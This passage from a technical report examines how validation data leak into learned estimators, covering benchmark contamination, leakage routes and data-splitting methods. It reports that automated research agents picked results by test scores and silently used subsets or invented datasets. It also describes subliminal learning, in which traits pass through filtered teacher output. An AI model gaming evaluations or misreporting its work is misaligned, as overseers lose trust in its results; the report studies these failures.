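| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Four copies raised the accuracy of the two larger models by about 16 points. Longer training reduced the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but made no detectable difference after training on 15 times the optimal number.

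To find out why, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model again and inserted all the leaked questions between the first and second Chinchilla. Every dose still raised accuracy after one further Chinchilla of fresh text, but after five (about 12 billion tokens for this model) none did, not even 144 copies. They got a similar result with OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Four copies of four tests raised its average accuracy by 17 points, and 87 per cent of that gain disappeared over the next 13 per cent of the remaining training. An advantage of about 2 points remained on two of the four tests.

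Bordt and colleagues describe the smallest model's leaked questions as completely forgotten, meaning that the leak no longer improved accuracy. The model answers a question by choosing the option with the highest probability, so a leaked answer can keep some of its extra probability without changing which option the model chooses. The loss advantage also shrank during the run, but a likelihood check needs a zero difference in log scores, which a zero difference in accuracy does not establish.

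A replication found a more persistent effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted the same questions, along with the material for nine other experiments, into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, or about seven Chinchillas. With the copies spread over the whole run, 4 copies added about 1 point of accuracy and 144 copies added 19. These gains are much smaller than those of the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table, as one would expect from the longer training. But when questions were inserted only between the first and second Chinchilla, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five more Chinchillas of training. The effect of 4 copies was also significant, though the effects of the doses in between were not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the 4-copy questions differed from the others.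 In models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the effect of leakage grew with size.

Later training can also bring back an effect that seemed to have vanished. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test. By the end of this training, the contaminated version did hardly better on the tests than a version trained without them.

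Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on separate, clean exercises. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for correct ones. In nearly every case the gap reopened to more than 2 points, with a maximum of about 4. After fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, as one would expect from memorised answers. After reinforcement learning, part of it carried over to similar tests that had not leaked, so the models had learned something useful from some of the leaked material. The error bars cover the finite number of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of this size.

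Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Fine-tuning on the MATH training problems lowered test loss for models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set but raised it for models pretrained on more, apparently because it overwrote what they had memorised. Their models were much smaller, and the copies were mixed throughout pretraining. It is hard to predict from these two studies whether fine-tuning a particular estimator would bring back the effect of a leaked record or help remove it.

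*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that recent base models, which have only been through pretraining, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. This suggests that some leaked text survives in large current models. In the controlled experiments, the loss changed long before a model could recite anything, so the records that a base model can recite are probably only a fraction of those whose probabilities leakage has raised.

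### What an estimator forgets and what it retains

The most important factor is probably how much new material follows a leaked record, relative to the size of the estimator. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B and a smaller version forgot at nearly the same rate once they allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the models' parameter counts. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of leaked copies fixed and trained for up to 16 times as long on fresh text. This lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because the fresh text diluted the advantage they had gained from the leak.

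Forgetting also requires the later training material to be new. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens after the leak, forgetting stalled and the model kept a permanent advantage on the leaked questions. Small scientific datasets can have the same problem. If the laboratory trains its estimator from scratch with 50 passes over its 10,000 records, any validation record among them appears 50 times, at regular intervals, with nothing new in between. The regular spacing makes the problem worse, since in the same experiments questions spread evenly through training had more effect than those concentrated near the end. An estimator that learns mainly from a simulator is less exposed, because the simulator can produce unlimited new artificial records.

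The settings of the training algorithm matter too. AdamW, a widely used algorithm, multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step, a process called weight decay. This gradually removes the direct contribution of earlier records. The share that remains is

share remaining = Π(1 − γₜ × λ) ≈ exp(−λ × Σγₜ), over all later steps t

where γₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the share falls to 1 per cent after about 150,000 steps. A laboratory that takes a pretrained model and fine-tunes it for 1,000 steps at these settings would leave 97 per cent of it in place.

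Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Without weight decay, forgetting still occurred but more slowly, and a measurable accuracy advantage remained after five Chinchillas. Because the formula tends to underestimate forgetting, they use it as a cautious estimate for models too large to experiment on. By that estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40 per cent of its training data, and the much larger Llama 3 405B only the first 10 per cent. The estimate is less cautious than it looks, because an early record also affects the path of later training, and this influence does not decay with the weights.

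Unusual records may affect a model for longer than test questions do. Bordt and Pawelczyk added marker tokens to some training texts and found that rare tokens left a stronger trace than random ones. A laboratory record with a unique sample number or an odd combination of doses might also leave a stronger trace, and Bordt and colleagues warn against extending their results on test questions to such data.

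A developer can influence some of these factors. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation based on a suite of purpose-built language models, recommends diluting sensitive text with more other text and controlling when it appears in training. The study adds that dilution may not remove the risks completely. Both practices require the developer to know before training which records are sensitive, and a developer who knows which records belong to the validation set can leave them out.

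## Listing the routes by which validation data reach the estimator

To keep validation records out of training, a developer must first work out how they might get in. The route may be obvious, such as a second copy of a file, or less direct, such as a downloaded model or a published law. A check should therefore begin with a list of these routes and the signs that reveal each one.

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) proposed a general definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In an estimator-scored check, the target is the outcome of a validation record. The estimator may legitimately use the theory, the conditions of the experiment and whatever it learned from other experiments. It may not use anything that depends on the validation outcomes, even a single average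 computed from them. The paper's main remedy is a "learn-predict separation", a strict boundary between the data a model learns from and the data it must predict.

Many researchers have failed to keep that boundary. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, all of which reported leakage and which together found errors in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. These counts are probably too low, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They also don't measure how common the problem is across science as a whole, because a field enters the list only after someone has found errors in it.

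Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, several of which appear below. Their classification also includes validation sets that do not represent the population of interest. Such a set can make a check misleading, but it isn't a route, because no validation record reaches the estimator. A learned estimator also often depends on simulators, pretrained models and text written by other models, which add further routes.

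### The laboratory's own files

Copied records are the simplest case. A culture may appear once in the raw log and again in a cleaned summary, and a random split can then put one copy on each side. Engineers also copy records on purpose, which is called oversampling. If deaths are rare at some dose, they may repeat those records to give them more weight in training. If the laboratory turns each such record into three and then sends a random fifth of the data to the validation set, about 96 per cent of the validation copies will have a twin in the training set. The sign of this leak is identical or nearly identical records on both sides.

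Related records can leak information even if none are copied. The 25 cultures in each experiment shared an unlogged temperature. Under the temperature theory, each culture's chance of survival is 0.3 in a warm incubator, 0.8 in a normal one and 0.7 on average. Suppose 20 cultures from one experiment are in the training set and only 6 of them survived. The incubator was then almost certainly warm. If anything in the records identifies the experiment, such as an unusual dose, the estimator can lower its prediction for the other five cultures from 0.7 to about 0.3.

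Knowing the temperature in this way raises the average log score by 0.09 nats per record, or about 90 nats over 1,000 validation records, but none of that gain would carry over to a new experiment. The developer can detect this leak by holding out whole experiments instead of single cultures and checking whether the score falls.

This mistake is common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that used different images of the same patients for training and testing, although it made a claim about new patients. In their list, one review of molecular biology found this kind of dependence in 42 of 59 papers, and one of satellite imaging found it in all 17. A milder case occurs in *LLM-ACES* (2026), a system in which a language model guides a search for differential equations. The system puts alternate points from each 20-point simulated trajectory in the training and validation sets.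 Most validation points therefore lie between two training points on a smooth curve, so a wrong equation that interpolates well can score well on them. The system uses these scores to rank candidate equations. One of its final tests is much harder because it starts the simulation from a different initial condition.

Preprocessing can also carry information across the split. Suppose some doses are missing, and the laboratory fills them in with a model fitted to all 10,000 records, including the survival outcomes. A validation culture that died will then tend to get a dose typical of cultures that died. The filled-in dose looks like an ordinary experimental condition, but it carries information about whether the culture survived. Choosing which measurements to keep by their correlation with survival in the full dataset has a similar effect.

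This problem affected four political science papers on predicting civil wars, which reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older method. One paper had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a filled-in dataset, and the fourth had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Such errors show up as a drop in the score when someone refits every preprocessing step on the training set alone, and nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

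### Settings and checkpoints

Validation data can reach an estimator through its developer's choices even if no validation record changes its weights. During training, engineers regularly save versions of the network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to keep. Suppose the laboratory has 16 equally good checkpoints and keeps the one that gives its favourite theory the highest score on 1,000 validation records. If the chance part of each average score is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the chosen checkpoint's score will be too high by 0.01 × 1.77 = 0.018 nats per record, or 18 nats in total, which is enough to cancel the penalty for 26 extra bits of length. Choosing learning rates, network sizes and stopping times by validation score has the same effect, and repeated checks make it worse. The sign of this leak is a validation score logged before the final choice.

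Automated research systems make such choices quickly and often without anyone seeing them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can each take a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. The study used an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not know the answers from pretraining.

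To detect direct use of the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. A method without access to the flipped labels should not score noticeably above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. Neither system showed signs of training on the test set. In one run Agent Laboratory reported 71 per cent against a ceiling of 70, but it had evaluated its method on only part of the data. Both systems sometimes used a subset or made up a new dataset without disclosing this in the paper.

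The selection of results was worse. Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only their test results. Their test set corresponds to the validation set in this report. A system that chose by training and validation results would have kept its original choice, but both systems systematically favoured candidates with strong test results. An automated auditor given only the finished papers classified runs as sound or faulty with 51 per cent accuracy, about the level of chance. With the logs and code as well, it reached 74 per cent.

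The mid-2026 Scientist AI design seems to address this route, because Bengio and colleagues allow checkpoints to be chosen only by metrics from the fixed training dataset. More generally, nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers.

The rule is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to influence the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. If developers kept whichever checkpoint had the lowest error after deployment, they would favour checkpoints whose forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. Under the rule, developers cannot use outcomes observed after deployment to choose the current checkpoint. They may only add those outcomes to a larger dataset for a later training run.

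The rule does not by itself keep a validation set independent. It restricts where the metrics come from, but it doesn't require any part of the fixed dataset to stay out of training. A developer could train on the validation records, choose the checkpoint that scores best on them and still comply. If the validation set lies outside the fixed dataset, the rule stops developers from choosing checkpoints on it, but validation data can still reach the estimator by the other routes. Developers also have to keep the validation records out of training again for each run. The later dataset contains everything in the earlier one and may add new observations, so records held out from one Predictor's training can become training data for the next.

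### Pretrained models and simulators

An estimator built from an existing language model has also been trained on that model's data. If a laboratory published 50 of its experiments in 2024, their results may have entered the model's training data before anyone reserved them for validation. The simplest warning sign is that the results were published before the model's data collection ended. Stronger evidence is that the model performs worse on fresh material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, cites GSM1k, a faithful re-creation of a mathematics test with new questions, on which the accuracy of language models dropped by up to 8 per cent.

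Bengio and colleagues' design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, because they want the Predictor to learn only from data that distinguish observed facts from claims people made. This also removes pretraining as a route for validation data to reach the Predictor. However, they suggest experiments that fine-tune a pretrained model, which would reopen that route.

Validation data can reach an estimator that trains only on simulated records through the simulator's constants. Someone has to set these constants, such as how often incubators run warm, and may fit them to all 400 experiments, including those in the validation set. The simulated records then reflect chance outcomes in that set.

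In the regression discussed earlier, fitting 200 coefficients inflated the total log score by 200 nats, or one nat per coefficient. For large samples, roughly the same holds for any constants fitted to the validation set by maximum likelihood. If the validation records are only a tenth of the data used for the fit, the inflation on them is about a tenth of a nat per constant. A simulator with 20 constants tuned to all 10,000 records would then inflate the score on 1,000 validation records by only about 2 nats. A simulator that contains a neural network with thousands of weights could inflate it by hundreds of nats. A calibration file that lists validation experiments among its inputs is a sign of this leak.

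### Text written by a model that saw the data

Developers now train models on large amounts of machine-written text. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens in Indian languages for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), although it used only a small part of them for Super. It also used distillation, training each of the two models to match a larger model's output probabilities over 1 trillion tokens.

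Suppose the laboratory uses a language model that has read all 400 experiment reports to write practice problems for the estimator. One problem might mention that high doses rarely help in a warm incubator. This sentence summarises outcomes that include those in the validation set, but a search for sample numbers would miss it because it copies no record. The best way to detect this route is to check whether the language model had access to the validation records.

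Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that filtering the text may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat, although its fine-tuning data don't mention animals.

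In the 2025 experiments, this largely required the teacher and the student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if two networks begin with the same weights, under suitable conditions, training one to imitate the other on any subject moves its weights in a direction aligned with the other's, which can also affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

Later work found that transfer does not require a shared base model, but that sharing one makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. With small teachers and students built on the same model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining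 data both differed, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student built on the teacher's model named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a student from another model family did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

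Findings also differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, taught a teacher model an arbitrary numerical function, which is closer to the outcomes of 10,000 cultures than a fondness for cats is. They generated 50,000 examples from a small random neural network with four inputs and four outputs. After training, the teacher explained 92 per cent of the variance in new outputs. It then wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, from which the researchers removed all digits and every word that appeared in the task prompt. A student built on the same base model and trained on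 this material explained 38 per cent of the variance. A linear formula fitted directly to the original examples explained 27 per cent, so the student had learned some of the function's nonlinear part.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variance, though it learned to answer in the right format. Text alone was enough for counting letters, a simpler skill that the base model already had in a weak form, and the student's accuracy on it rose from 27 to 60 per cent.

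The risk is therefore greatest when a likelihood estimator trains on the probabilities of a teacher that saw the validation set and shares its base model. NVIDIA's distillation used a teacher's probabilities, but the teacher was a larger model with different weights. It's also unclear whether the effect extends to individual records. Dubiński and colleagues measured the transfer of a general rule, which a student could learn without learning the chance outcome of any one example, and leaked chance outcomes cause most of the distortion in a validation check. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by using a teacher that never saw the validation records.

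### Information that arrives during the check

An estimator with access to a search engine or the laboratory's file server may find a validation outcome while scoring the record, even if its weights are clean. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls this search-time contamination and notes that it inflates results even on tests that were clean when they were built. It appears in the logs as a search or download. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for automated research under scientists' direction, uses separate auditing agents to catch forbidden downloads and prevent test-set leakage.

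Stored notes can leak validation data just as a live search can. Some systems for machine-learning competitions keep a library of lessons from past winning solutions. Their developers have sometimes excluded the competition under test by name, but *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that a later edition may reuse the earlier one's code. For example, a gold-medal entry in the second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize borrowed from the first contest's winning solution. The paper recommends ordering tasks by date or by cause, so that a system draws only on what came before.

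Sometimes a field in the record reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Laboratory staff may throw out dead cultures early, so the number of days a culture spent in the incubator would nearly reveal whether it survived. A single field that predicts the outcome suspiciously well is a sign of this problem.

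### Theories that already contain the data

The last route is through the theory, so it also affects direct checks. Suppose another research group fitted a dose–response law to the laboratory's published results, some of which are now in the validation set. If the law has three fitted constants, fitting them adds at most about 3 nats. The search for the law may add much more, because the group may have tried hundreds of formulas and published the best match. A law is suspect if it was published after the data or cites them.

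Bengio and colleagues would record a published theory as a claim someone made, with its source and date, rather than as a fact. This keeps the Predictor from accepting a law merely because it was published. The date also helps show whether the law's inventors could have seen a given record. But labelling a law as a claim doesn't remove the influence of any validation data used to fit its constants.

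A theory generator built on a language model may have memorised many such laws. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a test of equation discovery, was created because older tests relied mostly on textbook physics that language models could have memorised. *LLM-ACES* measured this problem in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The model proposed equations over 100 rounds, and in each round it was given its previous best attempt and that attempt's error. It exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations from a physics collection and 17 of 63 systems of differential equations. When the researchers replaced the names of the 63 systems and their variables with generic labels, it recovered only 2.

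Memorisation does not account for all of that drop, because a competent physicist can also infer what kind of equation to expect from a name such as "pendulum", and using that knowledge is legitimate. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that the methods it compared each recovered the right form for less than 10% of the 239 altered or invented problems in *LLM-SRBench*. Recall may still help with these problems, because altered equations can keep recognisable parts, as *A-SR* (2026) notes.

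A theory generator can recall known laws, since its job is to propose good theories from any source. Recall becomes leakage when the recalled law's form or constants came from the validation records. A learned estimator adds a further risk, because it may give a famous law a high likelihood on the basis of its name. If the score changes when the developer describes the same theory in neutral terms, the name has affected it.

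### The inventory

| Route | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied records | Identical or nearly identical records in both sets | Remove duplicates before dividing the data, and oversample only afterwards |
| Related records | Scores fall when the developer holds out whole experiments | Keep each experiment on one side |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Scores fall after refitting on the training set | Fit every step on the training set alone |
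| Settings or checkpoints chosen on the validation set | Logs show validation scores from before the final choice | Choose on other data, which then count as training data |
| Pretraining corpora | The records were public before the model's data collection ended | Use later or unpublished records, or a model with known training data |
| Simulator tuned to the validation data | Calibration files list validation experiments | Recalibrate without them and simulate again |
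| Synthetic data | The writing model had access to validation records | Use a writing model that never had access |
| Retrieval at query time | Searches, downloads or stored notes in the logs | Run the check offline, without notes from later or related work |
| Fields that reveal the outcome | One field predicts the outcome suspiciously well | Remove fields that would be unknown before the outcome |
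| Theories fitted to the validation data | The theory is newer than the data or cites them | Check it on records collected after its publication |

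## Dividing the data so that the check stays independent

Most of these remedies keep certain records separate from the rest, so the developer has to divide the data before training anything. That means deciding which parts the project needs, whether to split the data by single records or by larger groups, and how much data each part should get.

### The parts

A laboratory with a learned estimator uses data to train the estimator's weights, tune its settings, generate and rank theories, and check the chosen theory. A check scored by the estimator is valid only if its records are not used for any of the first three tasks. The same is true of a direct check whenever the estimator helps to choose the theory.

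The other boundaries improve the choice of theory, but the check does not depend on them. If the laboratory ranks theories on the same records that trained the estimator, theory C can again beat theory D because of 25 lucky cultures. A clean check would expose the error, but the laboratory would have used it up on a theory that should not have won. Tuning needs separate records because the largest network nearly always has the lowest training error.

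### The unit and the size

The easiest method is to draw single records at random. Suppose the laboratory assigns each of its 10,000 records to training with probability 0.8 and to validation otherwise. Each validation culture has 24 siblings from the same experiment, and on average 19 of them are in the training set. The chance that none are is 0.2²⁴, less than one in a million billion. As in the earlier example, the estimator may infer the incubator's temperature from these siblings, which would raise its score by about 0.09 nats per record.

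Dividing the data by experiment ensures that no training record shares an incubator run with a validation record. The laboratory randomly selects 80 of its 400 experiments and reserves all 2,000 of their records for validation.

The disadvantage is a noisier check, because cultures from one experiment tend to score well or badly together. Suppose a single log score has a standard deviation of 1 nat, and two scores from the same experiment have a correlation of 0.3. If the 25 scores in an experiment were independent, their sum would have a variance of 25. The correlation adds 25 × 24 × 0.3 = 180, for a total of 205, which is 8.2 times as much. In general,

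effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where n is the number of records, m is the number per experiment and c is the correlation within an experiment. The 2,000 validation records are therefore worth about 244 independent ones, and the standard error of their average score is 1/√244 = 0.064 nats. Someone who ignored the grouping would calculate 1/√2,000 = 0.022 and might take a difference of 0.06 nats for a firm result.

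| Experiments held out | Records | Effective sample size | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 61 | 0.128 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 122 | 0.091 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 244 | 0.064 |
| 160 | 4,000 | 488 | 0.045 |

How many experiments to reserve depends on the smallest error that the laboratory wants to notice. To detect a shortfall of 0.2 nats per record at two standard errors, it needs a standard error of 0.1, which takes 33 experiments. Detecting 0.1 nats takes about 131, nearly a third of the data. (These figures are for the score of one theory. The difference between two theories on the same records usually varies less.)

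Growing more cultures in the same 80 experiments would hardly help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 80/0.3, or about 267, no matter how many were grown. If the laboratory instead collected 2,000 new records from 400 experiments, with five cultures each, the effective sample size would be about 909.

With 80 experiments reserved for the check, 320 remain for the other three purposes. A fixed division might use 200 to train the estimator, 40 to tune it and 80 to rank theories. The estimator then learns from only half of the laboratory's data. Cross-fitting, described below, can let it learn from more.

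### Five ways to draw the boundary

Splitting the data by experiment is right if the theory has to predict new experiments in the same laboratory. If it has to predict results for new compounds, other laboratories or future conditions, the validation data needs to come from compounds, laboratories or later periods that are absent from the training set.

| Division | How the developer makes it | What it protects against | Main cost |
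|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw single records by lot | Memorised outcomes of single records, once copies are gone | Related records fall on both sides |
| Grouped | Draw whole experiments by lot | Shared conditions, such as an unlogged temperature | A smaller effective sample |
| Similarity-clustered | Cluster records that resemble each other and keep each cluster together | Near-copies and close variants | It needs a measure of similarity, and the check may be too hard |
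| By source | Hold out a whole incubator, laboratory or publisher | Habits and faults peculiar to one source | With few sources, one unusual source can decide the result |
| By date | Hold out everything after a cutoff | Outcomes that were public when training took place | Changes over time also lower the score |

A developer can combine these methods, for example by reserving the most recent experiments and then removing training records that closely resemble them.

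### Similarity: CleanSplit and DataSAIL

Leaving the test examples out of a training set does not make the two sets independent if the training set still contains close matches to them. In drug research, scoring functions predict how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Many developers train them on PDBbind, a database with measurements for about 19,000 protein–ligand complexes, and test them on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every training complex with every test complex by protein shape, ligand chemistry and the ligand's position in the protein. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49 per cent of the test complexes.

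They removed the matching complexes, about 4 per cent of the training set, and another 7.8 per cent to break up clusters of near-duplicates. They call the result PDBbind CleanSplit. The benchmark stayed the same, so they could train each model on both versions of the training set and compare the errors. The table gives the root-mean-square error in pK units, where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

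| Model | Trained on original PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, a new network by Graber and colleagues | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30. If the model gave each prediction as a normal distribution with the matching spread, its log score would fall by log(1.484/1.046) = 0.35 nats per complex. The method in the last row of the table involves no learning, yet on the original data it performed about as well as some published neural networks.

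A smaller training set can also raise a model's error, so the increase might not be due to leakage alone. Graber and colleagues have good evidence that leakage was the main cause for GEMS. By their thresholds, 144 of the 285 test complexes had no close match in PDBbind before the filtering. On those 144, training on the smaller CleanSplit instead of the original data lowered GEMS's error from 1.483 to 1.367. The version trained on the original data had an error of 1.223 on the whole benchmark, so its error on the other 141 complexes must have been about 0.88.

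The GEMS figure for CleanSplit may slightly overstate the network's performance. The network did much worse on CleanSplit at first and recovered after substantial changes to its architecture. If benchmark scores guided those changes, the network was partly tuned on the benchmark.

A laboratory should also not copy the filter's exception for training complexes that closely match a test complex but differ from it in affinity by more than one unit. The filter keeps them because such pairs can teach a model which small changes have large effects, but this makes the training set depend on the test outcomes. The filter removes close matches that would give the right answer and keeps those that would mislead, which could make the test harder than a truly independent one. Filtering on the experimental conditions alone avoids this problem.

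CleanSplit trims a training set to suit an existing test set. A developer who has not yet chosen a test set can look for a boundary that separates the data well in the first place. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program that does this. For single records, it tries to minimise

L = Σ sim(x, x′), summed over all pairs of records in different parts

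where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so DataSAIL looks for a good approximation. It calculates the similarity of every pair and groups the records into a fixed number of clusters. A standard optimisation method, integer linear programming, then assigns whole clusters to the training, validation and test sets so that L is as small as possible and each set is close to the requested size. On one toxicity dataset, about 50 clusters already gave good divisions, and more than 150 brought no further improvement.

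Joeres and colleagues trained five kinds of model on two standard collections of small molecules. DataSAIL's splits had a lower L than random splits and those made by two competing tools. Splits with a lower L generally led to larger drops in test performance. Joeres and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from earlier research, in which models that predict whether two proteins interact did very well on random splits but often performed close to chance on proteins unlike those in training.

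Some records describe a pair, such as a drug and a protein, and the developer may want to test only on pairs in which both are absent from the training data. If 80 per cent of the drugs and 80 per cent of the proteins go to training, and the measured pairs are spread evenly, 64 per cent of the pairs can be used for training and 4 per cent for testing. DataSAIL discards the other 32 per cent, which combine a training drug with a test protein or the reverse. Every binding model that Joeres and colleagues tested did substantially worse on this kind of division than on any other.

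L can be low even when some validation records are copies of training records. With 8,000 training records and 2,000 validation records, the sum covers 16 million pairs, and an exact copy adds only 1 to it. An earlier measure averages the similarity between each test record and its nearest training record. Joeres and colleagues call it incomplete because it counts only the largest leak for each record. The largest leak may matter most in a likelihood check, so a developer should look at both measures.

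Clustering can also make a check too hard. Joeres and colleagues warn that a DataSAIL division gives overly pessimistic results if the model will be used on data similar to its training data. A theory that the laboratory needs only for familiar doses should not fail because the validation set contains only unfamiliar ones. Clustering can put most of the deaths in one part if similar records tend to have the same outcome, so the developer should require similar proportions of survivors in each part.

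### Sources, dates and date-limited language models

Suppose the laboratory ran 80 experiments in each of five incubators. Holding out one incubator yields the same 2,000 validation records as before, but the check now also covers faults peculiar to an incubator, such as a thermostat that reads half a degree low, because the estimator was trained on no data from the one held out. However, the standard error of 0.064 no longer covers all the uncertainty, because it treats the 80 experiments as independent when they share an incubator. Holding out each incubator in turn shows how much the score depends on which one is held out, although five scores give only a rough idea of how the estimator would score on a sixth.

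Dividing by date works even when the developer cannot inspect the training data. A model finished in 2024 cannot have been trained on the results of an experiment run in 2025. The relevant date is when the outcome first became known, which may be long before publication, since scientists also share results in talks and preprints.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) divides PDBbind to limit the similarity of proteins and ligands across the sets, and builds another test set from complexes deposited in a public database since 2020. Using both methods makes sense because a complex deposited in 2021 may contain a protein that has been in the training set for years. *GRIPHIN*, a later binding model, has been tested on the older benchmark, CleanSplit and the *Leak Proof PDBBind* division. Comparing results across several divisions shows how much a score depends on how the data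 are divided.

The main difficulty with splitting by date is that other things also change over time. If the laboratory bought a new cell line in 2025, scores on the 2025 experiments may fall even though nothing leaked into the earlier ones. The developer can compare scores on the recent experiments with scores on a random sample of older ones that were also held out. If a clean estimator scores worse only on the recent experiments, the cause is probably change over time.

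A developer who needs a language model can extend this method by training one only on text written before a cutoff. Suppose every suitable existing model was trained on the 50 experiments that the laboratory published in 2024. A new model trained only on text up to the end of 2022 can still serve as an independent estimator for them, as long as the results did not circulate before the cutoff.

The cutoff has to apply to every stage of training. Web pages often keep their original date after somebody edits them, so the developer needs archived copies from before the cutoff and should discard documents with no reliable date. Fine-tuning examples written by a newer model, or settings chosen on post-cutoff questions, would also introduce information from after the cutoff.

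A date-limited model is trained on less text, and none of it covers later methods, so its likelihood estimates may be worse. Training a separate model for every cutoff is also expensive. A laboratory that can run new experiments can usually save money by using an existing model and validating theories on results newer than the model. Date-limited models are most useful for evidence that nobody can collect again, such as records of a past epidemic.

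The date labels in the mid-2026 Scientist AI design would make such a division easier, as long as they are right.

### Cross-fitting in the ATLAS experiment

With a fixed division, each record can be used for training or validation, but not both. Cross-fitting trains several estimators on different parts of the data and scores each record only with estimators that were not trained on it. A recent example comes from ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's particle collider near Geneva.

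In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) measured how often collisions produce a Higgs boson far above its usual mass. The theories under comparison differ in the strength of this signal, μ, which is 1 in the Standard Model of particle physics and 0 if the process never happens. Nobody can calculate the likelihood of a collision exactly, because it depends on everything that happened to the particles on the way through the detector. ATLAS trained neural networks on simulated collisions, called events, to estimate it.

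Each network is a classifier. It receives 14 measurements of an event and learns to distinguish events from one physical process from those of a fixed reference sample. When both kinds are equally common in training, the ideal output is s = p/(p + p_ref), where p and p_ref are the probability densities of the event under the process and the reference. The ratio of the two densities is therefore

p/p_ref = s/(1 − s)

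An output of 0.8 means the event is four times as probable under the process as under the reference. A known formula combines the ratios for the processes into a likelihood for any value of μ. The reference density cancels when ATLAS compares two values of μ.

For each process, ATLAS divided the simulated events into ten sets. To score each set, it trained a separate group of networks, called an ensemble, on the other nine sets and averaged the networks' estimated ratios. The smallest process had about 240,000 simulated events, so each set contained about 24,000 and the other nine contained about 216,000. Each network trained on a different random 80 per cent of those 216,000, or about 173,000 events. Each ensemble had 10 to 70 networks, for a total of 100 to 700 per process. ATLAS used the larger ensembles for the processes least like the reference.

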